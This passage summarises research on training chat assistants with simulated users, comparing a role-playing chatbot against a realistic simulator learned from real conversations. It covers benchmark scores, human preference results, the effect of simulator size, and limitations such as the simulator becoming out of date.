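Training with the role-playing chatbot made no detectable difference to real users. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic simulator to both the untrained assistant and the one trained with the role-playing chatbot. It beat the latter 57.3% of the time. The two trained assistants differed only in the simulator used, so this is good evidence that realism matters.

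Suh and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Schatzmann and colleagues had used for telephone systems. When paired with the role-playing chatbot, the assistant trained with that chatbot scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the realistic simulator scored 88.7. When paired with the realistic simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, a difference that testing only with the role-playing chatbot would have missed.

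The untrained assistant scored 60.9 with the realistic simulator, so training with the role-playing chatbot had raised the judges' scores by 12 points even with a more demanding simulated user. Real people, however, did not prefer the trained assistant. The tasks differed, so the two findings aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reliable judge is still needed even when the simulator is realistic.

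Larger simulators improved the assistant only when they had learned from real users. Training with a 32-billion-parameter version of the realistic simulator raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Larger role-playing chatbots produced no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

The study with people was limited to writing tasks, and WildBench had shown some of the largest benefits for creative writing and no significant benefits for mathematics or programming. Participants did not try the assistants trained with a real opening message or a personality, so the evidence for an advantage over the best role-playing methods comes only from WildBench. That benchmark may also favour the realistic simulator, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as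 the simulator's training data, although the researchers kept those requests out of the training data.

Even a realistic simulator can become out of date as RL changes the assistant. Its data show how people responded to the assistants of 2023 and 2024. The assistant being trained may give answers unlike any in that data, and the simulator then has to extrapolate how people would react. Suh and colleagues propose limiting how far a simulated conversation can move from a real one and retraining the simulator on new conversations with people.
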